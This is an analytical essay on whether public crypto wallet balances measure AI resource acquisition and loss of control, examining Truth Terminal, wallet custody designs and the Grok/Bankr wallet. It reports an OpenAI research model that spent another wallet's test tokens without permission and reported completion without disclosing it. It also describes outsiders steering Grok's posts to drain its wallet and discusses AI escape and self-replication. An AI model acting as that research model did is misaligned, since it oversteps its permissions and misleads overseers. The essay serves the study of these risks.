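# On-chain balances as a measure of AI resource acquisition

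## What is an on-chain balance, and why might it indicate loss of control?

An on-chain balance is the quantity of tokens that a public blockchain records at a given address. Anyone with an internet connection can look one up. Some addresses are now linked to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The best-known example is the chatbot Truth Terminal. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that the chatbot's holding of a single joke currency rose above $1 million.

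A large on-chain balance can raise the worry that an AI has acquired a lot of money and that perhaps nobody can take it back. Whether that worry is justified depends partly on how blockchains work and partly on what "loss of control" means.

### What a blockchain shows and what it hides

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, without a bank as intermediary. The computers agree on each new batch of entries, which is then very hard to erase or change. The entries track tokens, which are units that people can hold and transfer. Users pay fees on the Ethereum network in its native token, ether, but anybody can issue a new token. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold it at a fixed price, usually one US dollar. A memecoin is a token that gives its holder no claim on earnings or assets, and its price depends on the attention it attracts. Blockchains also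 store smart contracts, which are programs that can hold tokens and release them when conditions set in their code are met.

Tokens sit at addresses, which are strings of characters that software computes from a private key, a very large secret number. To move tokens, whoever has the key uses it to produce a digital signature, and the network's computers check that signature against the address. They don't check who or what produced it, so a transfer looks the same whether a person, a company's server or an AI agent signed it with that key. A wallet is one or more addresses together with the means of signing transfers from them. Many wallets generate their keys from a recovery phrase, a short list of ordinary words, and anyone who learns the words can spend the tokens without access to the owner's device.

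Balances are public because each computer in the network needs the transaction history to verify for itself that a sender has the tokens. (A few chains, such as Zcash, use cryptography to hide the history.) Websites called block explorers make the history searchable. A visitor pastes in an address and sees the tokens there and every transfer in or out, with its time and the address on the other side. Most explorers also show a total in dollars, called the marked value, which they calculate by multiplying each quantity by the latest market price. That price is not part of the ledger and may come from very few trades.

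Names are missing because nobody has to give one to create an address. Creating one takes little more than generating a random number, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to open accounts and move funds "without registration or identification" among the features of crypto that matter for AI. The owner's identity has to come from outside the chain. An owner may announce an address, an exchange may have checked a customer's passport, or an investigator may follow the transfers until they reach someone who can be identified. One owner can also have thousands of addresses, so the balance at one correctly labeled address is only a minimum for what the owner holds.

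### Loss of control, and why money comes into it

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably correct, constrain or shut down an AI system, but published definitions differ widely in what they require. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the Code with the Safety Report's previous edition, which defined the term similarly to the 2026 edition. They pointed out that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets the Code's definition already, while nothing on the market plausibly meets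 the Safety Report's. A single payment that an agent makes from a wallet against instructions might count under the Code's definition. Under the Safety Report's, the agent would also have to keep the money and prevent people from stopping it.

Experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control is, and the experimental evidence does not settle the question. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider it implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make an AI hard to control, such as strategic deception, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself to new machines, as "speculative" because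 the two studies they found had conflicting results. The studies cover models released through mid-2025, which are well behind today's systems.

An AI system acquires resources when it gains money, computing power, access or labour that it can use. Resource acquisition is part of the theory behind the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues graded, though it is not one of the eight. A system that pursues almost any goal with enough persistence will do better with more resources, so it will tend to gather them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

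In many threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and by what steps), the threat actor is a person who uses AI as a tool and already has a bank account, a home and a legal name. An AI that is itself the threat actor starts without these, and money is the obvious way to get substitutes. To keep running after its operator switches it off, the AI needs hardware somewhere else, which costs money. Marino and Juels describe how crypto can buy computing power and online services, and can pay people to do what software cannot do alone. The supplier need not know that the customer is an AI. A smart contract can guarantee payment on delivery, which helps when the two sides have no reason to trust each other and no court to turn to.

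Safety testers have treated money this way for some time. Marino and Juels note that tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. But an AI with money might still be stopped by an identity check, unless it paid a person to complete it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. In UK government tests that they reproduce, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and less evenly on other steps towards replication. Newer models have long since replaced both, so identity checks may be less of an obstacle now.

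### The case for watching balances

An on-chain balance avoids two weaknesses of most evidence about loss of control. Much of that evidence comes from the developers of the models, who choose what to test and what to publish. Nearly all of it also comes from artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies, and none earned a high mark for whether its findings carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test. A wallet's balance comes from transactions with real counterparties, and anyone, including a sceptic, can look up the address and get the same number without a laboratory having to disclose it.

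An on-chain balance also stays up to date. A test describes one model in one set-up at one time, while a blockchain adds new transfers within seconds or minutes and keeps the old ones, so an observer can see when the money came and how fast. Balances are also easier to compare than a trait like deceptiveness, because they are in familiar units. An analyst can compare two balances in the same stablecoin directly, or compare either with the price of a month's server rental.

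An AI outside human control could hold money at a blockchain address without identifying itself. Banks must identify their customers, and an AI has no identity to offer. Marino and Juels add that institutions generally cannot freeze a blockchain account or reverse a payment, which is why money launderers like crypto, and they presume that AI agents will find it useful for similar reasons. Blockchain addresses are therefore a sensible first place to look for an AI accumulating funds for itself.

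Marino and Juels go further, arguing that because crypto converts so easily into goods and services, acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable from the ability to acquire resources". They conclude that mere access to crypto should count as a dangerous capability, the term AI evaluators use for abilities that suggest a capacity for great harm. On this view, an on-chain balance is itself resource acquisition, publicly visible and already expressed in dollars. They also want researchers to build tools that monitor AI agents' known blockchain accounts and scan for unknown ones.

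This argument is strong, and for some assets it seems right. An agent that can freely spend $100,000 in stablecoins has $100,000 worth of options. A balance is much less equivalent to options when it is held in a token with hardly any buyers, because the argument depends on easy conversion. Marino and Juels are also writing about an ability to acquire resources, whereas a balance is the amount held at one moment, and someone may have given it to the agent. Their discussion of anonymity raises another difficulty, because an AI that raised funds through routine trading might not stand out from other traders. They also accept that crypto is less free from outside control than its reputation suggests. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money can ask customers to identify themselves.

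### An alarm or a measure of severity

Someone who points to an AI agent's $5 million balance could be making either of two claims. The first is that something has gone wrong, because an AI has money it should not have. This uses the balance as an alarm, and the exact amount hardly matters. A good alarm gives few false alarms and misses few real problems. The second claim is that the size of the balance shows how badly things have gone wrong, so that $5 million is worse than $50,000.

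The nearest thing to an official-looking precedent for a scale in dollars is the *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025 at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used that damage as a proxy for severity (how many people a scenario affects, and how badly) and also for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their scale runs from 0 to 100 and is logarithmic:

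score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Stix and colleagues score economic damage from 0, for one dollar, to 100, for $550 trillion, their figure for human extinction. They set a threshold at 62 points, or about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted level at which the US government's 2011 risk assessment would call a cyberattack on data a national-level event. They call outcomes below this threshold Deviation, those above it Bounded loss of control, and the most extreme Strict loss of control. They say that the boundaries are not exact and that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy. Because they lacked better data, they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence.

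Wallet balances should not be scored on this scale, even though both are in dollars, because the Playbook measures harm done and a balance measures resources held. An AI could hold $50 million for years without hurting anyone, or black out a city without owning any money. An AI that spends its money on computers for an attack reduces its balance while increasing its capacity for damage. Because the scale is logarithmic, a $5 million balance would score 45 and appear to be almost three quarters of the way to a national-level event, although the sum is only 1/280 of the threshold.

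An incident from June 2026 shows that unauthorized spending by an AI model can be alarming even when it does little financial harm. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes how OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading prototype, which involved putting smart contracts on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum whose tokens have no market value. The model had no funded wallet to pay the fees and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find. After failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a script that generated accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use. It checked 362 addresses, picked one with enough test ether, and signed with that wallet's private key. According to its reasoning log, it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable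 because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It then reported the task as complete without disclosing where the test ether had come from.

The incident is a serious warning sign because a model took funds it had no permission to use and did not mention it, but the funds had no dollar value. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the same steps on Ethereum's main network would have taken real ether from someone. Public balances would have been little help either as a warning or as a measure of the resources gained. Anyone using a block explorer would have seen a validly signed payment from an existing wallet, with nothing linking it to an AI. OpenAI found the incident only on September 25, three months later, after it had expanded its internal monitoring.

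### Six questions to ask about a wallet

Suppose a block explorer shows $5 million in a wallet that people attribute to Heron, a hypothetical trading agent. The wallet holds $200,000 in stablecoins and 40 million HERON, a token created by Heron's own project and priced at 12 cents. A headline saying that an AI has acquired $5 million beyond human control would be justified only if each of these questions had a suitable answer.

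1. Is the wallet the agent's? Perhaps the only link is a post by an anonymous fan. If the fan is wrong, the $5 million belongs to a stranger.
2. Who has effective control, meaning the power to move the funds and to stop others from moving them? If Heron's operator, the company that runs the software, holds the private key and can empty the wallet this afternoon, Heron has something more like an expense account. Real custody arrangements vary a great deal.
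3. What could be spent? Say that the only buyer of HERON is a liquidity pool, a smart contract that swaps one token for another, and that it contains $150,000 in stablecoins. However many HERON the agent sells, it cannot take out more than the pool has. The $5 million is now $350,000 at the very most.
4. Is the activity real? If one person controls all the addresses that traded HERON at 12 cents, the price is that person's invention.
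5. Who supplied the money? If the operator deposited the $200,000 as starting capital, Heron did not acquire it in any interesting sense.
6. Was the acquisition authorised? Here it is a "yes" that does the damage. If the operator told Heron to issue a token and collect the proceeds, the balance shows an agent doing its job.

The headline claim fails if any of the six answers is wrong. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between AI agents, makes some of the same distinctions. It treats unclear ownership, agents that exceed their mandates, and leaked or badly managed keys as separate risks with separate controls.

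Whether the agent was authorised is the hardest of the six questions to answer. In Marino and Juels's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. The operator approved the goal but not the fraud. Permission to make money therefore makes the balance weaker evidence of lost control, but it doesn't show that the agent stayed within bounds.

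The questions also differ in where the evidence is. Pools, trades and deposits leave traces on the blockchain, so a patient outsider can learn a lot about what the wallet's holdings could sell for, whether the trading is real and which addresses the money came from. Evidence of who has a copy of the key and what the operator told the agent to do is mostly in a company's servers and instructions. To get it, an observer has to rely on the operator or on someone who can inspect its systems, which removes much of the independence that made balances attractive as a measure.

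## What does the Truth Terminal wallet show?

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released Truth Terminal on X in the spring of 2024. By October strangers had sent its wallet so many tokens that headlines were calling it the first AI millionaire. Retellings often confuse three very different sums: the contents of that wallet, the total value of a token somebody else created, and the money of a foundation Ayrey set up later.

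### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Ayrey built the bot on Llama 70b, an openly available language model, and trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The training data came to about 500 megabytes. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes him as saying that two AIs talking to each other produced a "meme virus" and that he passed it on to the new model by writing a joke research paper about it. The bot posted shock humour, memes and existential musings. Burt Helm reported in The Information that it had only a few dozen followers at first.

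The first money came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had begun to follow the bot and joke with it. In July 2024 he gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which Helm describes as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. The wallet that later made the news is on a different blockchain, Solana, so this gift would not show up there unless someone had converted it.

In October an anonymous developer created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) on pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token on Solana. The name refers to a mock religion in the bot's posts. In their podcast *Truth Terminal* (2024), Andreessen and his business partner, Horowitz, trace the token back to the grant, which they say sparked the bot's ambition to have one. The bot then endorsed GOAT on X. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an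 "apparently independent choice" and reported a market capitalisation of just under $300 million about a week later.

People also began sending tokens to the bot. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) describes how an X user prompted it to create a Solana wallet, which others quickly filled. On 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, along with other memecoins. Five days later, BeInCrypto published *The AI Behind GOAT Meme Coin is Now a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), one of many articles with similar headlines.

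The Daily Dot attributed much of the attention to the story to an X account called AISafetyMemes, which wrote that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin "to help it escape into the wild" and that the AI had now spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. That figure was GOAT's market capitalisation, the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, but many readers took it to be the AI's own worth. The bot's wallet held 1.93 million of the roughly one billion GOAT, or about 0.2%, which would have been worth less than $300,000 at that market capitalisation.

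### Who held the keys

Ayrey himself settled the question of control on 21 October 2024, after a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts led traders to suspect that a human was writing them. GOAT fell by half in a day, according to Hoang (2024) in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* put the drop at nearly 60%, to a low of 21 cents, before a rebound to 39 cents. Ayrey explained that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it imitated what it had just seen.

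Ayrey also disclosed that he managed the bot's wallet, in a statement that ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* gives nearly in full. He wrote that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs, and that he would leave its holdings alone until a transparent governance process existed. He separately owned 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him, and said he had not traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked.

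Ayrey could therefore have emptied the wallet at any time. There is also no good evidence that the bot ever signed a transaction. BeInCrypto reported that the bot could only generate text and memes and could not create tokens or trade. According to the news site Unchained, the bot posted "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet" and asked for help setting one up. A chatbot's remarks about its own circumstances are weak evidence, but these fit Ayrey's account. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, replied by asking whether the bot's creator fully controlled the existing wallet, which the blockchain could not show. He also offered to help set up a wallet that the bot would control.

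It is harder to say how much control Ayrey had over the posts. In his October statement he insisted that the bot had written all its tweets and that he had not put information into its prompts. In the CIP interview he described a more active role, saying "I select branches on this" and explaining that he picked out the salient parts of the model's output and had it continue from there. Both accounts can be true, since someone who chooses among several continuations steers the result without writing it. It is unclear whether he chose the posts that went out on X, above all the endorsement of GOAT. Horowitz and Andreessen call the bot autonomous, whereas The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, an undated profile in a registry of crypto projects, describes it as "semi-autonomous", which is closer to Ayrey's description.

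### The foundation and the Fartcoin sale

The largest sum came from another memecoin, Fartcoin, which runs on Solana and, according to The Grid, originated in conversations involving Truth Terminal. The bot's wallet received about 20 million Fartcoin on 18 October 2024. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* noted that the wallet had by then collected more than 300 different tokens, most of them without any real value; Fartcoin was an exception, at least for a while.

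In January 2025 Ayrey announced that Truth Terminal had a foundation to manage its wallet and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* summarises what he wrote. At the start of the month he and a finance committee had discussed how to manage the holdings without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for a private, off-exchange sale and completed it at noon on 21 January. The buyer had to promise not to resell in a way that would affect market prices. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reported this condition as a requirement that the tokens be "held responsibly". ChainCatcher writes that the foundation sold "a portion" of the Fartcoin, while Jakobson's headline suggests it sold the whole holding. The foundation used part of the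 proceeds to buy more GOAT, which it planned to keep for the long term.

This was the legal entity that Ayrey had promised, or at least a first version of it. It is debatable whether he kept his other promise, of a transparent process before anyone touched the holdings. ChainCatcher's summary omits the committee's members, the buyer, the price and who held the private keys after the foundation took over. If Ayrey still had the only copy, he alone could move the funds, whatever the foundation's rules required, but control had become more widely shared if several people had to sign. Either way, the sale is strong evidence of human control, because people negotiated it, attached conditions and decided what to do with the money.

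Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution. His longer-term plan, which is the part of the case most relevant to loss of control, was for Truth Terminal to become an autonomous entity. The foundation was to protect it from outside interference and help it achieve its current objectives. He said the foundation had enough money to hire a team, make grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and would later support "self-improvement infrastructure" for the bot. An AI that had taken money against its operator's wishes might seek much the same things, but here the operator was proposing to provide them, so people could choose to give up their control of the wallet.

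There is little public evidence about what followed. The Grid lists the project as active and the bot as live. It also lists Loria, a framework, still in development, for systems of several AI agents. The profile names no foundation, trust or other legal entity. Neither the profile nor Ayrey's announcement indicates that the bot has received its own keys.

### From $40 million to $17,485

The published figures for Truth Terminal do not all count the same thing. The bot's holdings reportedly peaked near $40 million. Fartcoin could account for all of that, since 20 million tokens at $2 each come to $40 million. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto investment agents, gives a figure of $17,485 for 30 November 2025. If these two figures counted the same thing, they would suggest that the bot lost more than 99.9% of its holdings within about a year.

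| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $150 million | All GOAT in existence, whoever owned it, in the viral post that the Daily Dot reported |
| 15 October 2024 | $635,000 | The GOAT in one Solana wallet, from Arkham |
| October 2024 | $3.5 million | All coins in the bot's existing wallet, from CoinGape |
| Reported peak | About $40 million | The bot's holdings, with no fixed list of addresses |
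| 30 November 2025 | $17,485 | "Current AUM" (assets under management), from Yu and colleagues |

The $3.5 million figure comes from CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Makes a Proposal to AI Crypto Millionaire*. It is reasonably compatible with Arkham's figure, because one covers every token in the wallet and the other covers only GOAT, and GOAT's price was rising.

Outsiders cannot check which wallet the $17,485 figure describes, because Yu and colleagues put Truth Terminal in a middle category of observability, for projects that had dashboards or social media posts but no verifiable on-chain address. The figure could conceivably cover the GOAT that Arkham saw in 2024. If the wallet still held those 1.93 million tokens and nothing else, the figure would imply a price of 0.9 cents, roughly 98% below the level before the typo. The tokens in the study fell 88% to 99% from their peaks,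 so a drop of that size would not be unusual. But the figure would then exclude the GOAT that the foundation bought in January, any unsold Fartcoin, and cash from the sale. Either the foundation had spent or moved all of these, or they were at addresses that the figure leaves out.

The same study, however, includes Truth Terminal among 11 projects whose treasuries it analyses in detail. Yu and colleagues write that the project meets their criteria, which include a publicly known treasury address. They print shortened addresses for ten agents, but not for Truth Terminal. They find that its treasury made a loss overall.

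That loss is puzzling. The study works from daily balances, so it treats any tokens that arrive as a purchase at that day's price and any that leave as a sale. A wallet that only received gifts can therefore show a loss, if people sent it GOAT near the top and the price then fell. Fartcoin should have had the opposite effect. The 20 million tokens would have entered the calculation at their October 2024 price, when CoinGape valued the entire wallet at $3.5 million. If the reported peak is even roughly right, they were worth many times more when the foundation sold in January. The result should have been a gain of millions of dollars, and the GOAT that the foundation bought with part of the proceeds could not have lost all of it. The most likely explanations are that the study followed a different address from the one with the Fartcoin, or that its price data missed the Fartcoin sale. In either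 case, the loss would not be a measure of how much money Truth Terminal's foundation has.

The decline from $40 million to $17,485 should not be cited as the record of one wallet. Prices collapsed and the foundation sold tokens, but nobody can work out from these figures how much of the fall came from each.

### What the posts did

Even the October balance overstated what the wallet could buy. For the foundation's private sale of Fartcoin, the committee looked for a single buyer and restricted what that buyer could do, because a large sale on an exchange would have pushed the price down. GOAT's price depended partly on traders' belief that an AI was in charge, and it fell when a spelling mistake made them doubt this. If the wallet still held 1.93 million GOAT on 21 October, the market value of those tokens dropped from about $1 million to about $400,000.

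The bot's money came from a grant by Andreessen and from tokens sent by strangers, not from trading or selling a service. Many of the senders had an obvious motive. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, since anyone with a coin to promote could send some to the address, and everyone checking the bot's holdings would see it. Someone who had just created a token could do this for almost nothing and might make a large profit if the bot then mentioned it.

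Some people saw the episode as an early stage of an AI takeover, in which a persuasive model gets humans to act for it and give it resources. The newsletter amistrongeryet quotes that reading but rejects it, arguing that the story is about crypto and is much less interesting than it first appears. The sceptical view is right about custody and money, because the bot could not spend the tokens and many of the people who sent them were pursuing their own profit.

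The sceptical view understates the bot's influence. The model's posts coincided with large movements of human money and probably drove a good part of them. GOAT took its theme from the posts and climbed to almost $300 million in about a week after the bot endorsed it. The price fell by half when traders doubted that the bot was writing the posts, then partly recovered after Ayrey explained the mistake. This sequence is hard to explain if the posts were irrelevant, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because Andreessen's fame and the viral "AI millionaire" story were also drawing in buyers. Ayrey told CIP that the model had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf.

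Very little of this influence is visible in the wallet, because nearly all the money the posts helped move went between human traders without passing through the bot's address. Yu and colleagues counted 287,946 wallets that had held the project's token and found that 53.8% of them had lost money.

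## Who controls an AI agent's wallet?

Andy Ayrey could empty Truth Terminal's wallet, and outsiders know this only because he said so. Other projects divide control over an agent's money differently, so "the agent's wallet" can mean an account that the agent has never touched or one that only the agent can open. Control depends on who can sign a transfer, who can block one, and who can take the money back. These powers may belong to one party or several.

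### Five custody designs

In the simplest design, the operator holds the private key. The agent may propose payments for a person to sign, or its software may sign them with a key the operator has stored on a server. The second arrangement looks more autonomous because no one reviews payments before they go out, but the operator still has the key and can withdraw everything. A group can share control through a multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only when enough keyholders sign. Allen and colleagues note that online organisations governed by token-holder votes often keep their treasuries in such wallets.

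In the second design, a wallet service links the wallet to a social-media account, whose owner may never have asked for one. The service treats a login, or even a post from the account, as authority to pay. It can also refuse an instruction, since transfers go through its systems. The social-media platform has some power because it decides who can log in.

The third design gives the agent a delegated key or permission that the owner can revoke. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets let the owner cap the agent's spending per session or per transaction. A cap limits the damage before anyone notices a problem, but it doesn't prevent foolish payments below the limit.

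TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the documentation for a similar product on the TON blockchain, describes two separate keys. The agent generates an operator key and stores it on the machine where it runs. The user then creates a smart contract from an ordinary wallet, which records the user's address as owner and the public half of the agent's key. After that, the agent can sign transfers without the owner approving each one. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key, or set it to zero to deactivate the agent, but the documentation warns that a misbehaving agent could spend the whole balance before the owner reacts. The only cap on spending is the amount deposited. The contracts are an unaudited preview, so the code may not enforce this division of control as reliably as the documentation suggests.

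The fourth design keeps the key in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is hardware that isolates a running program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. The program can generate its key inside the enclave, and if the code has no function for exporting the key, neither the developer nor the hosting company should be able to copy it. The code might still let the developer withdraw funds. Spore.fun, a project in which agents evolve and reproduce, secures its agents with enclaves, according to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026).

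Headlines about AI millionaires imply the fifth design, a key that only the agent can use. This design is very difficult to build without an enclave, because whoever administers an ordinary computer can generally read its memory and disk. Suzuki's experiment shows the difficulty. He built a tiny neural network whose 416 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are all computed from a private key by a fixed formula. A test version of the Solana blockchain stored a fingerprint of the weights and rejected any step by a network whose weights did not match it. The agent signed every step with its own key and ran for 2.36 days.

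This design ties the agent's identity to the key more tightly than usual, but it doesn't stop other people from using the key. Suzuki concedes that an operator can still halt or seize the agent, and that the system assumes the key is kept safe but does not secure it. The host computer also had to resume the run twice. Because the network's weights are derived from the key, anyone who copies the key can rebuild the network. In Suzuki's tests, networks with different keys diverged, while a control with the same key showed no divergence.

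| Design | Who can sign | Who can block a transfer | Who can take the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key held by the operator | The operator, and the agent if its software can use the key | The operator | The operator |
| Wallet linked to a social-media account | Whoever controls the account, through the wallet service | The service, or the platform by locking the account | Whoever controls the account, if the service cooperates |
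| Delegated authority with a spending cap | The agent up to the cap, and the owner | The owner, by setting a cap or revoking access | The owner, if the agent has not spent it |
| TON's owner and operator keys | The agent up to the whole deposit, and the owner | The owner, by revoking the agent's key in time | The owner, if the agent has not spent it |
| Key sealed in an enclave | The code in the enclave | The host, by switching off the machine | Nobody, unless the code allows it |
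| Key that only the agent can use | The agent | The host, by switching off the machine | Nobody |

For every row of the table, if the wallet holds stablecoins, their issuer can also block transfers by freezing them, even if the key is perfectly hidden. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, which issue the two main dollar stablecoins, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

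### What a valid signature leaves open

Because the chain checks only signatures, an ordinary address looks the same whether the operator holds the key, an enclave does, or both the agent and its operator have copies. The chain also doesn't record whether a person approved a payment that a model proposed.

Yu and colleagues surveyed ten crypto investment agents. Only three actively traded with pooled funds, while two followed passive strategies and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten (AIXBT, Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) had public addresses whose transactions anyone could audit. Even for these four, Yu and colleagues could not verify whether the software executed transactions autonomously or a person signed them by hand.

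Eliza runs on ElizaOS, an open-source framework. Trading on a blockchain requires optional plugins, from a registry of more than 90, and outsiders cannot audit how a particular deployed agent has configured them. The framework's code therefore shows only what an agent might be able to do. Yu and colleagues also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, another agent framework. The interviews suggested that many of the visible agents were only basic connections between existing services, well short of the autonomous traders described in the marketing.

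An address that trades every 90 seconds all night is probably run by software. But that software may not be an AI agent, since simple trading bots behaved like this long before language models existed, and a person may have set its strategy that morning.

A blockchain can sometimes show that an agent does *not* have sole control. An outsider who finds a wallet like TON's can read the owner's address in the contract and see that the owner can withdraw funds without the operator key. Sole control is much harder to show, because copying a private key leaves no trace on the chain, and valid signatures, however many, don't prove that only one party could have made them.

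### The Grok wallet

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had a wallet that xAI did not set up and that grew to hold hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bankr, a third-party bot that launches tokens and moves crypto in response to posts, created the wallet, as it does for every X account that interacts with it.

On 7 March 2025 an X user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that DRB reached a market capitalisation of $38 million within three days. Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator, so it received a share of the trading fees, partly in ether and partly in DRB.

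At first, Bankr acted on Grok's posts, so the money could be moved by Grok or by any stranger who got Grok to post a suitable instruction. A stranger did so later that day, and about 4 ether of fees left the wallet. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. Bankr's developer, known as Deployer, explained that Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet", as quoted in ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*.

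The wallet kept receiving fees after the cut-off. ForkLog reported a total of more than $500,000, and Peaster put the fees from this period alone at over $600,000. So the balance grew fastest while Grok could not spend any of it. Someone with the login to Grok's X account probably could have spent it, since ForkLog notes that users can also manage their wallets on Bankr's website. Peaster wrote that it was unclear whether the X team would respond to the earnings. Deployer recommended using them to buy and destroy DRB.

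Bankr later rewrote its software and left out the block on Grok, so Grok's posts could move money again. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) describes the omission but does not date the rewrite. On 4 May 2026, an outsider got Grok to issue an instruction to Bankr that sent 3 billion DRB out of Grok's wallet. The outsider moved the tokens to a second wallet and quickly sold them.

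Neither Grok nor Bankr could reverse the transfer. Deployer said that 80% of the funds came back and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. But a group called the DRB Task Force said in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that the outsider offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. BeInCrypto reports that the money went back to Bankr, which has since restored a stricter block on Grok and added a setting that lets account owners disable payments triggered by replies on X.

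Bankr maintains that it held no keys and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. It may be right about the keys, because the wallet used technology from Privy, a company that links wallets to ordinary logins. But this understates Bankr's power. Bankr decided which posts became payments, which gave it a large share of effective control even if it never saw a private key. It had blocked Grok's instructions for a time in 2025, and BeInCrypto writes that Bankr signed and broadcast the May 2026 transfer.

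The reports give the same number of stolen tokens, 3 billion DRB, but different dollar values. BeInCrypto gives both "roughly $150,000" and "near $174,000", while CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. Crypto News Live's *How a Free NFT Drained $174K From Grok's Crypto Wallet* (2026), a blog post and the weakest of these sources, gives $184,530 and attributes the figure to the block explorer Basescan. The figures from $150,000 to $184,530 imply a price of 0.0050 to 0.0062 cents per DRB, a 23% gap that could easily come from using different price feeds or checking a few hours apart. The tokens seem to have been worth about $150,000 to $185,000 at quoted prices. None of the reports establishes how much the outsider received for them.

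A six-figure sum left the wallet without anyone at xAI or Bankr deciding to send it. Nothing in the case suggests that Grok wanted the money, and xAI could have retrained Grok or switched it off at any point. A company can therefore have full control over a model but very poor control over the effects of its output.

### Automation, autonomy and agents that nobody can stop

Bankr's wallet made Grok's payments automatic, and projects that sell wallets for agents often describe this as autonomy. Allen and colleagues list the claim among the common misconceptions about crypto and AI, and distinguish two meanings of autonomy. *Intelligence autonomy* is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and many AI agents already have a good deal of it. *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what people usually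 mean when they call a smart contract autonomous.

A wallet lets an AI agent pay and trade without a person approving each step. Allen and colleagues point out that software can do this through conventional financial systems too. Having money doesn't make the agent smarter, and whoever runs its servers can still shut them down.

Their argument defeats the simplest version of the "AI millionaire" worry, because an operator who cannot recover the money can still keep the agent from spending it by stopping the program. This works only if somebody knows where the agent is running and has authority over the machine. That is true for most commercial agents today, but it might not be for an agent designed to avoid such control.

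Allen and colleagues also take that possibility seriously, and use the term *unstoppable autonomous agents* for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it) and copy itself elsewhere. Decentralised computing networks make the problem worse because no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. The legal position is also unclear. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* assumes that a person or institution remains the legal principal while software does the work. Allen and colleagues ask whom the authorities could reach if no human were directing the transactions.

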